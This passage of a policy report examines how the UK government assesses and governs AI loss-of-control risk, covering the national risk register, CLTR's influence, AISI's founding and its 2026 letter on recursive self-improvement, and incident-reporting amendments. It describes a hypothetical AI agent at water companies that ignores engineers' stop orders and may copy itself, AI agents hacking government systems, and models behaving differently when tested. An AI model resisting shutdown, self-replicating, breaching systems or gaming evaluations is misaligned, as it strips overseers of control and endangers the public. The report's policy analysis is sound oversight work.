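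| Set up departmental risk units, a chief risk officer and an independent institute (£8.3 million a year) | No equivalent in the risk documents | Absent |
| Maintain a standing "red team" to look for weaknesses (£800,000 a year) | Expert panels challenge each assessment | Partly adopted |
| Review progress on resilience every year | Ministers give Parliament an annual resilience statement | Partly adopted |
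| Create a safety authority for defence software (£5 million a year) | No equivalent in the risk documents | Absent |
| Lower the discount rate the Treasury applies to future costs and benefits | No equivalent in the risk documents | Absent |
| Fund a full evaluation of the electricity grid's resilience | The register scores a national power cut but contains no such evaluation | Absent |
| Lead other countries on extreme risks, including through a treaty | No equivalent in the risk documents | Absent |

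For several of the recommendations, absence from the register is little evidence that the government rejected them. The register is a list of emergencies, so it is an unlikely place to announce a discount rate or a rule about nuclear weapons. The Ministry of Defence's AI strategy, to which CLTR gave input, is a better place to look for the military proposals. A chief risk officer would more naturally appear in the 2022 Resilience Framework, which set out the government's plans for preparing for emergencies, so we cannot tell from the register whether ministers accepted that idea.

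The partial matches are also weaker evidence of CLTR's influence than their number suggests, because most concern themes that many people were discussing. The register largely omits the detailed proposals that would have pointed to *Future Proof*, such as a vulnerability rating beside each score. *Future Proof* itself noted that the Integrated Review, the foreign and security policy published in March 2021, had already called red-teaming a priority.

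### The change from two years to five

The clearest match between *Future Proof* and a later change is the assessment's time horizon. The horizon had been two years for every risk, but by the 2023 edition it was five years for non-malicious risks, according to Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*. The longer period matters for rare events because they have more time to occur. A disaster with a 0.3 per cent chance of happening in any year has about a 0.6 per cent chance over two years and 1.5 per cent over five, which moves it from the second likelihood band to the third.

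CLTR plausibly helped to bring this about. *Future Proof* criticised the assessment for neglecting future risks, although its risk-management chapter did not propose a number of years. Mercer, CLTR's chief executive, then made a more specific request with Ord and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The centre's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, which all three signed, asked the government to extend the horizon "well beyond two years". The paper is undated, but its reference to "last year's Integrated Review" places it in 2022.

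Their paper cited the House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning, which had made the same criticism in 2021. It observed that the assessment neglected risks that develop slowly or are unlikely to occur within two years. It also called for a government chief risk officer and an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, which closely resemble two parts of the plan in *Future Proof*. The committee may have taken these ideas from CLTR, from Ord's original paper, or from the private companies where such officers are common.

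The government had also begun to reconsider its method before CLTR made its case. Ord and colleagues wrote in June 2021 that an external review of the assessment was already under way. Covid-19 had given officials a strong reason to hold one by showing that the estimate of 100 deaths was badly wrong.

In Cambridge's separate submission of September 2021, Maas and colleagues told the Cabinet Office to take a long-term view and to keep catastrophic and existential risks in scope. The submission adds less to the other two documents than it seems to, because it came partly from the same people. Whittlestone and Haydn Belfield had contributed to both the submission and *Future Proof*, and Ó hÉigeartaigh helped write the submission before he signed the joint paper.

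CLTR's standing is also hard to separate from Oxford's. Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General, said in 2021 that the government needed to follow the work of organisations like Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. That September the prime minister quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations. Ord was *Future Proof*'s lead author but was better known for his own book on existential risk.

These texts show that the recommendations and the government's changes were similar and which came first, but not whether anyone in the Cabinet Office acted on CLTR's advice. The choice of five years is no evidence of that either, since *Future Proof* did not ask for five years and the joint paper asked only for much more than two. CLTR probably added some support to a case that others were also making, and the government was already reviewing its method. Drafts from that review might show when officials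 first considered five years and whom they had consulted by then.

The extension has so far made little difference to how officials assess AI risks. They kept the two-year limit for malicious acts, which include most misuse of AI, and they do not score AI itself, so neither limit applies to it.

### The government's answer on loss of control

On 20 February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked whether the next edition of the register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis replied five days later that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the Chronic Risks Analysis also covered it. He added that DSIT kept its own AI risk register, which spanned national security, defence, the economy and society and included loss-of-control scenarios. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange.

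Jarvis neither promised an entry in the national risk register nor ruled one out. But his answer shows that officials had written down loss-of-control scenarios, so the government knew of the danger. He did not say how likely officials thought the scenarios were, how much harm they expected, or which minister would take charge. Without those details, outsiders cannot compare the scenarios with the register's entries or judge whether anyone has planned for them.

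Where a risk is recorded affects who prepares for it. The government writes the national register for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary organisations as well as its own departments. A hospital can read the entry on power cuts and check its generators, but it cannot prepare in the same way for a scenario in a departmental register that Jarvis described in two sentences. DSIT was broken up in July 2026, and its AI risk register presumably moved to the Cabinet Office with the rest of AI strategy.

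Since Jarvis's answer, ministers have said more about loss of control, apparently without changing its place in the register. The July 2026 guide still lists AI among the chronic risks, and neither its list of the most significant risks nor its account of new ones includes a loss-of-control event. After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website, Narayan, the AI minister, promised "robust ways for government to respond to agentic AI incidents" in his October speech. Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* (2026) reports that the work will look at how to contain an incident and support those it affects. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI are taking part.

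On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AISI thought AI capabilities might outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. He also said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement on AI, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Such an agreement would provide some of the international leadership that Ord and colleagues had wanted, but on only one of their extreme risks. The government does not appear to have announced a change to the register by the start of December.

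### Scoring a loss-of-control event

To put loss of control in the register, officials would need to describe an event precisely enough to score it. They might, for example, describe an AI agent that several British water companies use to manage their treatment plants. The agent keeps changing pump and chemical settings after engineers order it to stop, and the companies cannot lock it out.

Officials would first have to decide whether the emergency began when the engineers lost control of the agent or when it started to depart from its instructions, perhaps weeks earlier and unnoticed. Deciding when it ended would be harder. People can see when a flood has gone down, but engineers who shut down one copy of the agent may not know whether it has made others.

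This is easier for a sudden failure than for a slow one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and traces each step by step from hazard to harm. The water example is sudden, so it could in principle be an acute risk. If companies and public bodies slowly handed over so many decisions that people could no longer take them back, there might never be a day on which to declare an emergency. That gradual loss of control fits the chronic category better.

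Officials next have to define the reasonable worst case. For floods, they can use long records to judge which scenarios are plausible and which are extreme. AI specialists disagree about what is plausible. Some think a system beyond human control could kill everyone, while others would exclude that as too unlikely to plan for. The agent's abilities also depend on the model it runs on, which the water companies might replace before the assessment was finished.

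Officials would then have to choose a time horizon, and the register's division between malicious and non-malicious risks works badly here. If nobody intended harm, the five-year period should apply. But the government uses two years for malicious threats because they can change quickly. An agent that breaks into computers behaves much like a hostile hacker, and its abilities may change just as quickly. The choice could alter the score. An event with a 2 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 4 per cent chance over two years, which scores 3 for likelihood, and almost a 10 per cent chance over five, which scores 4.

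The 2 per cent is invented for the example, and officials would struggle to find a better number because past cases are few and small. An agent's breach of a website shows that systems can exceed their instructions, but it is little help in estimating how often one might disable a region's water supply. Officials could ask experts instead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm over the next five years at 10 per cent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming current trends continued. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion.

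Those estimates do not transfer easily to the register. Taken at face value, they would give many AI risks a likelihood score of at least 4, the same as a pandemic. But a loss of $100 billion is a far lower threshold than a million deaths, and neither has to occur in Britain. The 18 risks also probably overlap. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 85 per cent. Officials would need to ask the experts about one British scenario, with one definition of harm, and see how far their answers differed.

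Impact might be the easiest part to estimate, because the register already contains a similar event. In the new water entry, an attacker plants malware in a water company's control systems, and the company can no longer monitor or operate them. Recovery could take months. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this entry has the same scores as the attack on data centres, so its impact is moderate. Officials could start with that rating and adjust it for the number of companies using the agent.

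The national risk register's impact scale stops at 5, so a disaster that killed everyone would get the same score as a severe pandemic. The scale suits events from which the country recovers, whereas *Future Proof* defined existential risks partly by the absence of any recovery.

### Whether to add an entry

Critics of a new entry could argue that the register already covers the consequences. People without water need tankers and bottled supplies whether a criminal, a storm or an AI agent cut them off. The government prepares for common consequences so that it does not have to predict every cause. More entries would add to planners' work and might not change what they prepare. DSIT's register also lets specialists consider loss of control in detail without reducing it to two scores.

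They could add that a score based on little evidence can do harm. Ministers might read a likelihood of 4 as a careful measurement and move money from floods, which are far better understood. A low score could be worse. Before Covid-19, the register included an estimate of up to 100 deaths from a new disease, and Ord and colleagues blamed it for plans that focused too heavily on influenza.

Supporters have a good precedent in climate change. The government classes it as a chronic risk, but the register includes scores for the floods and heatwaves that climate change makes more likely. The same approach would keep AI as a whole among the chronic risks and give a sudden loss of control its own acute entry. The guide already tells those responsible for each risk to show how chronic risks, including AI, cause or worsen emergencies. In 2023 the government also described AI's risks as partly acute.

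The register already includes other uncertain risks. The scores for the new digital outage risk range from 1 per cent to above 25 per cent for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Officials could publish an equally wide range for an AI agent. They could also revise it as models changed, since in 2025 they began updating risks whenever the evidence required it, according to *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025) by BCI, a professional body for business continuity.

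The argument about common consequences is the strongest objection, but it covers only the aftermath. Tankers can replace the water supply, but they don't stop the agent. To stop it, officials would need to know who could shut it down, how to find any copies, and what to do if the company running it was abroad or refused to cooperate. Plans for a power cut or an ordinary cyber attack do not cover all of these points, and the last leads to the calls for emergency powers that Parliament has heard.

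On balance, the case for an entry on one narrow, sudden scenario is stronger than the case for an entry on loss of control in general. Officials could describe the water example, borrow most of its impact score and admit that their likelihood estimate is little better than a guess. Even with a poor estimate, the entry would require them to name a minister and write a plan they could test in an exercise. Gradual loss of control would stay in the Chronic Risks Analysis. Human extinction would have no suitable place in either document, because the register's impact scale doesn't go high enough and the Chronic Risks Analysis has no scale.

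## Records and participants' accounts of the AI Safety Institute's founding

The government has done much more about frontier AI outside the risk register than in it, mainly by creating AISI and the taskforce that preceded it. Published accounts give most of the credit to then prime minister Rishi Sunak, a few of his advisers and the heads of three AI companies. Several think tanks published reports too late to have prompted the taskforce but early enough to have influenced the institute. By November 2026, AISI was advising the prime minister.

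### From taskforce to institute

Ministers announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model on which companies build other products. Ministers first presented the taskforce mainly as a way to give Britain its own capability in these models and to spread their safe use through the economy and public services. In June they appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* shows that by then they were putting safety research first.

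| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CLTR publishes *Future Proof* |
| 24 April 2023 | The government announces the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million |
| 24 May 2023 | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| 12 June 2023 | Sunak says the three companies will give Britain early or priority access to their models |
| 13 June 2023 | The Tony Blair Institute proposes a national AI laboratory called Sentinel |
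| 18 June 2023 | The government appoints Hogarth |
| August 2023 | CETaS and CLTR publish their joint briefing |
| 7 September 2023 | The taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce and names its advisory board |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launches AISI on the second day |

Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the advisory board moved to AISI with him, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. AISI was to test models before and after their release and examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely", which the government described as unlikely but extreme.

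The UK government's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), explained why the state should run safety tests itself. Developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also required secret knowledge that only governments have, for example about weapons.

Officials chose four areas for the first evaluations. They would measure how far a model could help someone commit cybercrime or make a weapon, and how easily an attacker could break its safeguards. They would also study harm to society, including discrimination and damage to democracy. They planned to assess loss of control by checking whether a system could deceive its operators, copy itself or resist intervention. They might also track whether AI could be used to create more powerful AI, which became the main subject of AISI's letter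 to the prime minister three years later.

The government limited AISI's powers from the start. AISI would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. It would rely on companies to share information voluntarily.

In 2021 GCHQ dismissed machines with general intelligence as science fiction. Under three years later, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented the founding paper with a foreword quoting the wartime codebreaker I.J. Good: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The official view had changed considerably, though Donelan admitted that some of the risks were contentious.

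### The people who designed it

Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chairs the government's research agency ARIA, helped design the taskforce in spring 2023, according to TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024). Clifford says on his own website that he led the design work. The UK government's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) lists his appointments in the technology department. He represented the prime minister at the summit from 1 August 2023 and joined AISI's advisory board on 3 November, but the list includes no post for the spring. The claim that he led the work, rather than helped with it, therefore rests on his own word.

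Clifford told TIME that governments had protocols for talking to one another, but "until last year they didn't have that for OpenAI and Anthropic". He knew the heads of the leading companies well and thought he could bring them and the government together. This helps to explain why the institute's work came to depend on cooperation with the companies it tests.

Ministers modelled the AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had successfully bought Covid-19 vaccines for Britain in 2020, rather than on anything in the literature on AI risk. A venture capitalist led the Vaccine Taskforce, which had direct access to the prime minister and could hire and spend faster than an ordinary department. The government promised the AI taskforce the same "agility and delegated authority", and again chose an investor to lead it.

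Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, has a claim to credit for the later stages of AISI's founding. The Oxford Martin School's page *Henry de Zoete* credits him with leading Britain's approach to AI, including the summit and the creation of AISI. This is compatible with Clifford's account of the taskforce, since the two men may have led different parts of the work. But both accounts come from pages meant to present their subjects favourably.

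The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Sunak there that AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound consequences for government, jobs and national security. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," Sunak recalled.

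That meeting took place a month after ministers announced the taskforce, so it cannot explain the decision to create one. It more plausibly influenced ministers' later decisions to shift the emphasis from British capability to safety, and then to announce a summit and access to the companies' models. It may also have strengthened Sunak's existing view, since he presumably invited the three men because he thought the subject important.

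Sunak was recalling the meeting three years later, and he has since become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* calls him the "driving force" behind the summit, which supports his claim to have led the policy but does not show whose arguments convinced him.

Hogarth had formed his view of AI risk before he took the job. In April 2023 he argued in a Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, that companies were racing towards a technology they did not understand. He opened the essay with an evening at the home of a London AI researcher. In both men's accounts, then, the people who raised the alarm worked in AI. An idea from a think tank could still have reached either man through an official or a private briefing that he might not remember or mention.

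### What the dates allow

Of the think tanks, the Tony Blair Institute has the strongest claim to have influenced AISI. Its report, *A New National Purpose: AI Promises a World-Leading Future of Britain* (2023), proposed Sentinel, a national laboratory that would research and test safe AI and eventually supply the technical expertise for a British and an international regulator. The report mentioned the Foundation Model Taskforce, which already existed, so it could not have prompted the taskforce's creation. But AISI opened almost five months after the report was published, so the government had time to borrow from Sentinel.

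The AI Safety Institute and the Blair Institute's proposed Sentinel were both to be public laboratories where technical experts examined the most advanced models, and both were meant to serve other countries as well as Britain. But Sunak had announced the companies' promise of access the day before the report came out, so ministers were already moving towards testing models. The government also left out the closest link to regulation that the Blair Institute had wanted. The report may have strengthened the argument for turning a temporary taskforce into a permanent laboratory, but the resemblance alone does not prove it. A draft of the founding paper that used the name Sentinel, or an official's account of reading the report, would be much better evidence.

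CLTR published *Future Proof* almost two years before the taskforce was set up, and AISI does some of what the report asked for. But the report's costed AI proposals did not include a state laboratory with access to companies' unreleased models, and this access is AISI's most distinctive feature. CLTR may have helped to make extreme AI risks a respectable subject in Whitehall, but the overlap between the report and AISI's work is too general to show that the taskforce was CLTR's idea.

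Jade Leung, one of the report's contributors, became AISI's chief technology officer. She could have brought ideas from the report with her even if no minister had read it. She had also worked on AI elsewhere, so not all of her expertise came from CLTR.

CETaS and CLTR published their joint briefing in August 2023, too late to influence the taskforce's creation, Hogarth's appointment or the first promise of access to models. It could have helped shape the institute's remit, since the briefing and AISI's four areas of evaluation both covered everyday harms and possible catastrophes. But by then many people were asking ministers to address both. The government also said that AISI would work closely with the Alan Turing Institute, CETaS's parent institute, but this does not show that ministers used CETaS's research.

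RUSI's 2020 study for GCHQ was early enough to have influenced the AI Safety Institute, but it treated general AI as a distant prospect, while the taskforce started from the belief that the most advanced models might soon be dangerous in themselves. The study, RUSI's best-known work on AI, is therefore unlikely to have led to the institute, though RUSI could have advised officials privately in 2023.

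The government's launch announcement included statements from company heads, foreign ministers, universities, the Alan Turing Institute, techUK and the Startup Coalition, which represents young technology firms. It included none from RUSI, CLTR or the Tony Blair Institute. This is weak evidence about who advised the government, since press releases are meant to display support and rarely reveal who gave advice, but it does show whose approval ministers wanted to advertise.

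### Security officials and the new name

From September 2023, three of the seven members of the taskforce's advisory board came from the security side of government. They were Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Clifford was vice-chair. The other members were two AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a doctor who led the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

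They were there to provide knowledge that people outside government lack. A chemist outside government can judge whether a model's answer about a toxin is correct, but may not know which details a hostile group still lacks. GCHQ knows things about cyber attacks that it cannot share with a company. The connection has continued, and in May 2026 AISI's interim director was Adam Beaumont, previously a senior AI official at GCHQ.

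On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks, such as AI-assisted cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. Ministers said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

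The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from AISI's scope. The cut reversed the government's 2023 plan to evaluate biased outputs and systemic discrimination, for which it had named the Ada Lovelace Institute among the bodies whose work it would build on. Some commentators saw the new name as a gesture to the Trump administration, which disliked talk of AI safety.

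Kyle said that AISI's work would not change, and Hogarth said it had concentrated on security from the start. Much of this was right. AISI had tested for cyber and weapons risks since it opened, and it continued to work on loss of control. In 2026 its researchers were studying whether models recognise a test and behave differently during it, which could make a dangerous system look safe. They had also published research on whether chatbots can change people's political opinions. But the government had dropped part of AISI's original remit, so the change was greater than Kyle had suggested.

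CETaS and RUSI had long argued that AI was a national security matter, and the new name suited their work better. CETaS also had a route to the board through its research for GCHQ. But the security agencies had been part of the project since 2023 and had their own reasons to prefer the change, so they probably did not need a think tank to suggest it.

### The objection that a small network narrowed the agenda

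In September 2023 Politico published *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, which reported that people and organisations linked to effective altruism had gained influence over government policy. Critics feared that this group's concern with human extinction had drawn ministers' attention away from existing harms, such as discrimination by algorithms. Just before the summit, more than 100 unions, campaign groups and researchers complained to Sunak that he was giving large technology companies too much of a voice and leaving out the people most affected by AI.

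The participants' backgrounds make the complaint plausible. Hogarth had invested early in Anthropic. Clifford was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading companies, and Sunak remembers three of them as the people who warned him. The launch announcement quoted all three welcoming the institute. An interviewer for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, introduced Clifford with Politico's description of him as Britain's most powerful tech adviser.

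Hogarth sold his Anthropic stake after joining, and may have given up a great deal of money by doing so. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion in early 2023 and were considering a valuation of $900 billion by May 2026. Clifford had to declare his outside interests. These steps reduced the risk that either man would favour a company for money, but they could not make the group's opinions more varied, because people can share a view of the future without having a financial interest in it.

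Critics also disagreed about what the government should do instead. The House of Lords communications and digital committee found in *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024) that the government had become too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety". The peers wanted more effort to gain the benefits of AI and more attention to near-term security and social risks. They thought some fears of extinction were exaggerated, but still asked AISI to publish an assessment of how AI might lead to catastrophe and what the warning signs would be.

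The campaigners, by contrast, cared most about workers' rights, discrimination and corporate power. The 2025 name change addressed some of the peers' concern about security but strengthened the campaigners' complaint. The charge of narrowness therefore covers at least two criticisms, and a government could satisfy one group while angering the other.

Clifford answered the charge when he gave evidence to a Commons committee in late 2023, according to a transcript published by the UK Parliament. He said the organisers had taken "a quite broad view". The summit had held sessions on bias and discrimination as well as misuse, and the organisers considered electoral interference and misinformation to be safety issues too. He disliked the division between short-term and long-term risks, because problems expected in 2024 were only weeks away.

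The founding paper supports him, since it made harm to society a separate area of evaluation. But a list of subjects does not show how much money or staff time each received. In 2026, according to The Star, AISI worked on cyber threats, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people's behaviour. By then ministers had removed bias from its focus. The government's reply is therefore convincing about its plans in 2023, but less so about what AISI became.

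Later events have made the concern with extreme risks easier to defend. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, called the decision to found AISI an increasingly shrewd bet after three years in which AI agents had hacked governments and terrorists had tried to use language models as weapons. Campaigners could accept this and still object to how ministers made the decision, because a small group may identify one danger correctly and leave out others that its members seldom encounter.

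### AISI as an adviser to the prime minister

AISI's authority comes largely from its tests. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In the same period its researchers tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. They found that the newest models could finish it much faster.

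No law guarantees that access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned that AISI cannot compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. It also receives no information about how the leading models are trained. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the report in the Commons, and Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

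Burnham had shown less interest before he took office. Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself and were trying to fit it into their other plans. By late November, Burnham was speaking of a dangerous tipping point.

On Saturday 28 November, the weekend before he said so, he questioned Amodei and Hassabis about their research and the pace of progress. On Sunday AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent him a four-page letter. De Zoete is presumably the same man who advised Sunak in 2023. If so, one of the institute's founders was now briefing a prime minister from another party.

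AISI's letter to Burnham was mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which then builds the next. The institute said this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute also warned that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would work on much more capable systems.

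The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that the letter's reasoning drew on three years of AISI's own research and on figures from companies and independent organisations. In August, Anthropic's Claude models had done most of the work, under human supervision, on 26 per cent of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days' work every day. Anthropic had not yet recorded a fully autonomous process for developing a new model.

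AISI thought that even partial automation could be dangerous. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work. Errors that those systems miss could carry over into the next generation of models. Governments might also learn about problems late, because companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some.

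The directors did not claim to know when or how much progress would accelerate. Shortages of computing power, shortages of new training data and AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results might all slow it. They acknowledged that many of the figures were developers' own estimates. AISI can test a finished model itself, but it has to rely more on the companies for evidence about how they use AI in research.

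On Monday 30 November Burnham read out AISI's conclusion about losing control of AI, including its admission that it remained "highly uncertain", to the Liaison Committee, the MPs who chair the Commons select committees. He had the letter published that afternoon. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems.

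Burnham also announced an AI cabinet committee, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street. Ministers use cabinet committees to settle matters that cut across departments, so the prime minister now has a regular forum for weighing AI's benefits against its risks. He promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Its four parts would be human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is used for good. AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offer its expertise to other countries.

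AISI's conclusion went from its directors to the prime minister and then to Parliament in about a day, without intermediaries and with its wording and uncertainty intact. This was an unusually direct route for advice to reach a decision-maker. CLTR, by comparison, had waited years for changes to the risk register that only partly resembled its proposals.

But the speed was partly due to preparation. Burnham's office said he had been talking to AISI over several days, and no one could have planned a G20 programme and a new cabinet committee between Sunday and Monday. AISI may have written the letter partly to set out in public what it had already told him. The letter is therefore better evidence of what he relied on to explain his position than of when he was persuaded.

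Burnham had other reasons to act. A cyber attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, and he said AI tools had assisted the attack. He told the committee that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The company heads were also worried. On the same Monday, Amodei announced a six-week delay to the next stage of Anthropic's latest model to strengthen its safety, according to the Associated Press. AISI probably influenced how Burnham described the danger more than his decision to speak about it.

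Think tanks responded quickly. Krasodomski published his Chatham House article on the G20 presidency in December, after Burnham had announced his plan, so the article cannot have inspired the plan, though it may help the government carry it out.

AISI plans to draft voluntary standards for monitoring advanced models, disclosing how far research is automated, and managing the risks. Developers currently decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they follow their own rules. Stuart Harvey, head of the data company Datactics, told ITPro that the government should go further and consider making transparency a condition of operating in Britain (*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Burnham has so far asked companies to be transparent, and forcing them to open their models to AISI would require a new law.

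## Parliamentary evidence on incident reporting and emergency powers

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, could supply part of that law. It began as a measure on cyber attacks in general, but by October 2026 ministers were using it to seek powers over AI incidents. CLTR had asked for incident reporting in June 2024 and for emergency powers in September 2025, but the parliamentary record shows that campaign groups and individual members were mainly responsible for getting such ideas into amendments. Ministers rejected those amendments. They changed their position on reporting only after AI agents broke into real systems in summer 2026.

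### CLTR's case for incident reporting

Aviation authorities collect reports of what goes wrong, investigate the causes and circulate the lessons. If a faulty sensor nearly brings down one airline's aircraft, other airlines can check theirs. In CLTR's policy paper *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane argued that Britain needed a similar system for AI. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, yet DSIT had no central, up-to-date picture of them.

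Reports would show officials how AI was failing in practice, so they could correct the rules. In a major incident, the reports would help departments respond quickly and investigate the cause afterwards. They might also give AISI and the Central AI Risk Function, the DSIT unit that assessed AI risks, early warning of larger harms.

Some sector regulators would collect reports anyway, but Shaffer Shane thought they would miss the new kinds of harm from frontier AI. A failure in a foundation model can affect many sectors at once and fall outside any single regulator's remit. Government departments might wrongly stop people's benefits because of an algorithm. Companies might detect someone using a model to develop a biological weapon. AI companions and therapists could harm people who trusted them, as when a system encouraged a Belgian man to end his life in 2023.

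The paper made three recommendations to DSIT:

1. Set up a system for government to report incidents in its own use of AI. Officials could do this by extending the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies describe the algorithms they use.
2. Ask regulators and experts where the most worrying gaps are.
3. Build a team that can monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database.

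DSIT could have started on all three without an Act of Parliament. Reports from AI companies would have been harder to get, because companies have little reason to volunteer bad news about their products.

The comparison with aviation also has limits, because an airline knows when one of its aircraft has nearly crashed, but a council may not notice that its software has been wrongly refusing people for a year. Even a carefully designed AI reporting system would therefore miss many incidents. The paper's main complaint, however, was that officials learn about incidents from the news, and the system would still catch some of those.

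### The powers in CLTR's 2025 report

CLTR published its report on AI security incidents on 25 September 2025, according to Whittaker's law firm summary, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The government was then expected to introduce an AI bill, and CLTR set out what the bill should contain. It argued that ministers lacked "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and that AI companies' voluntary commitments were "imperfect and fragile".

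CLTR modelled its plan on Britain's approach to biological security. The government would gather information about threats from frontier AI, require proportionate precautions and rehearse emergencies with the leading companies. In an emergency, it would have legal powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct what they did and restrict access to their models. CLTR also wanted companies to report serious incidents and the government to publish a national AI security strategy.

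With these powers, ministers could respond to the runaway agent at several water companies by first requiring the developer to hand over the agent's logs and a list of its other customers. They could then order the developer to suspend the agent. If that failed, they could cut off access to the model it ran on, though this would also affect every other business using the model.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful AI companies, but the expected bill did not arrive. By December 2025, according to the House of Lords Library, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, was considering "specific areas where we may need to act" instead of one large bill. Getting AI rules into law soon therefore meant adding them to another bill, and the cyber security bill was the obvious candidate.

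### The reporting amendments of February 2026

The government introduced that bill on 12 November 2025 (DSIT, 2025). It updates 2018 regulations that require providers of essential services, such as energy, transport, water and health, to protect their networks and report serious incidents.

In written evidence to the bill's committee, PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, pointed out that the reporting rules have a gap because they are based on an incident's effects, such as how many users it affects and how long it lasts. If an AI system at a power company failed in a new way but caused little damage, the company would treat it as an ordinary fault, and the same model might later fail in the same way somewhere more important.

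The group proposed three changes. A new kind of AI failure would count towards making an incident reportable, even if staff had prevented the harm. Reports would have to describe the AI system and its part in the incident. The national cyber incident team would then have to pass the technical details to AISI within 72 hours.

Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who later asked about loss of control in the risk register, tabled amendments to this effect. The first two match PauseAI UK's draft word for word, so PauseAI UK almost certainly wrote them. Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, moved them on 5 February 2026. Nobody mentioned CLTR in the debate, which TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) reproduces. In arguing for the changes, PauseAI UK cited CLTR's 2023 briefing with CETaS, which had called for developers to share information with regulators, but not CLTR's 2024 paper on incident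 reporting.

Spencer told the committee that he had not discussed the amendments with Mohamed. He understood them as a way to gather data on AI's role in cyber breaches, and he spoke mostly about hackers who buy tools online and use language models to probe systems. PauseAI UK had been at least as concerned about systems that fail without any attacker. The committee therefore heard the proposal explained mainly in terms of misuse, although it covered loss of control as well.

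Narayan, the AI minister, refused the amendments. He said that the bill did not single out any other source of risk for reporting and that naming AI would give it "undue priority". He called the bill "technology-agnostic" and pointed to AISI as evidence that the government was dealing with AI risks in other ways. Spencer withdrew the amendments without a vote.

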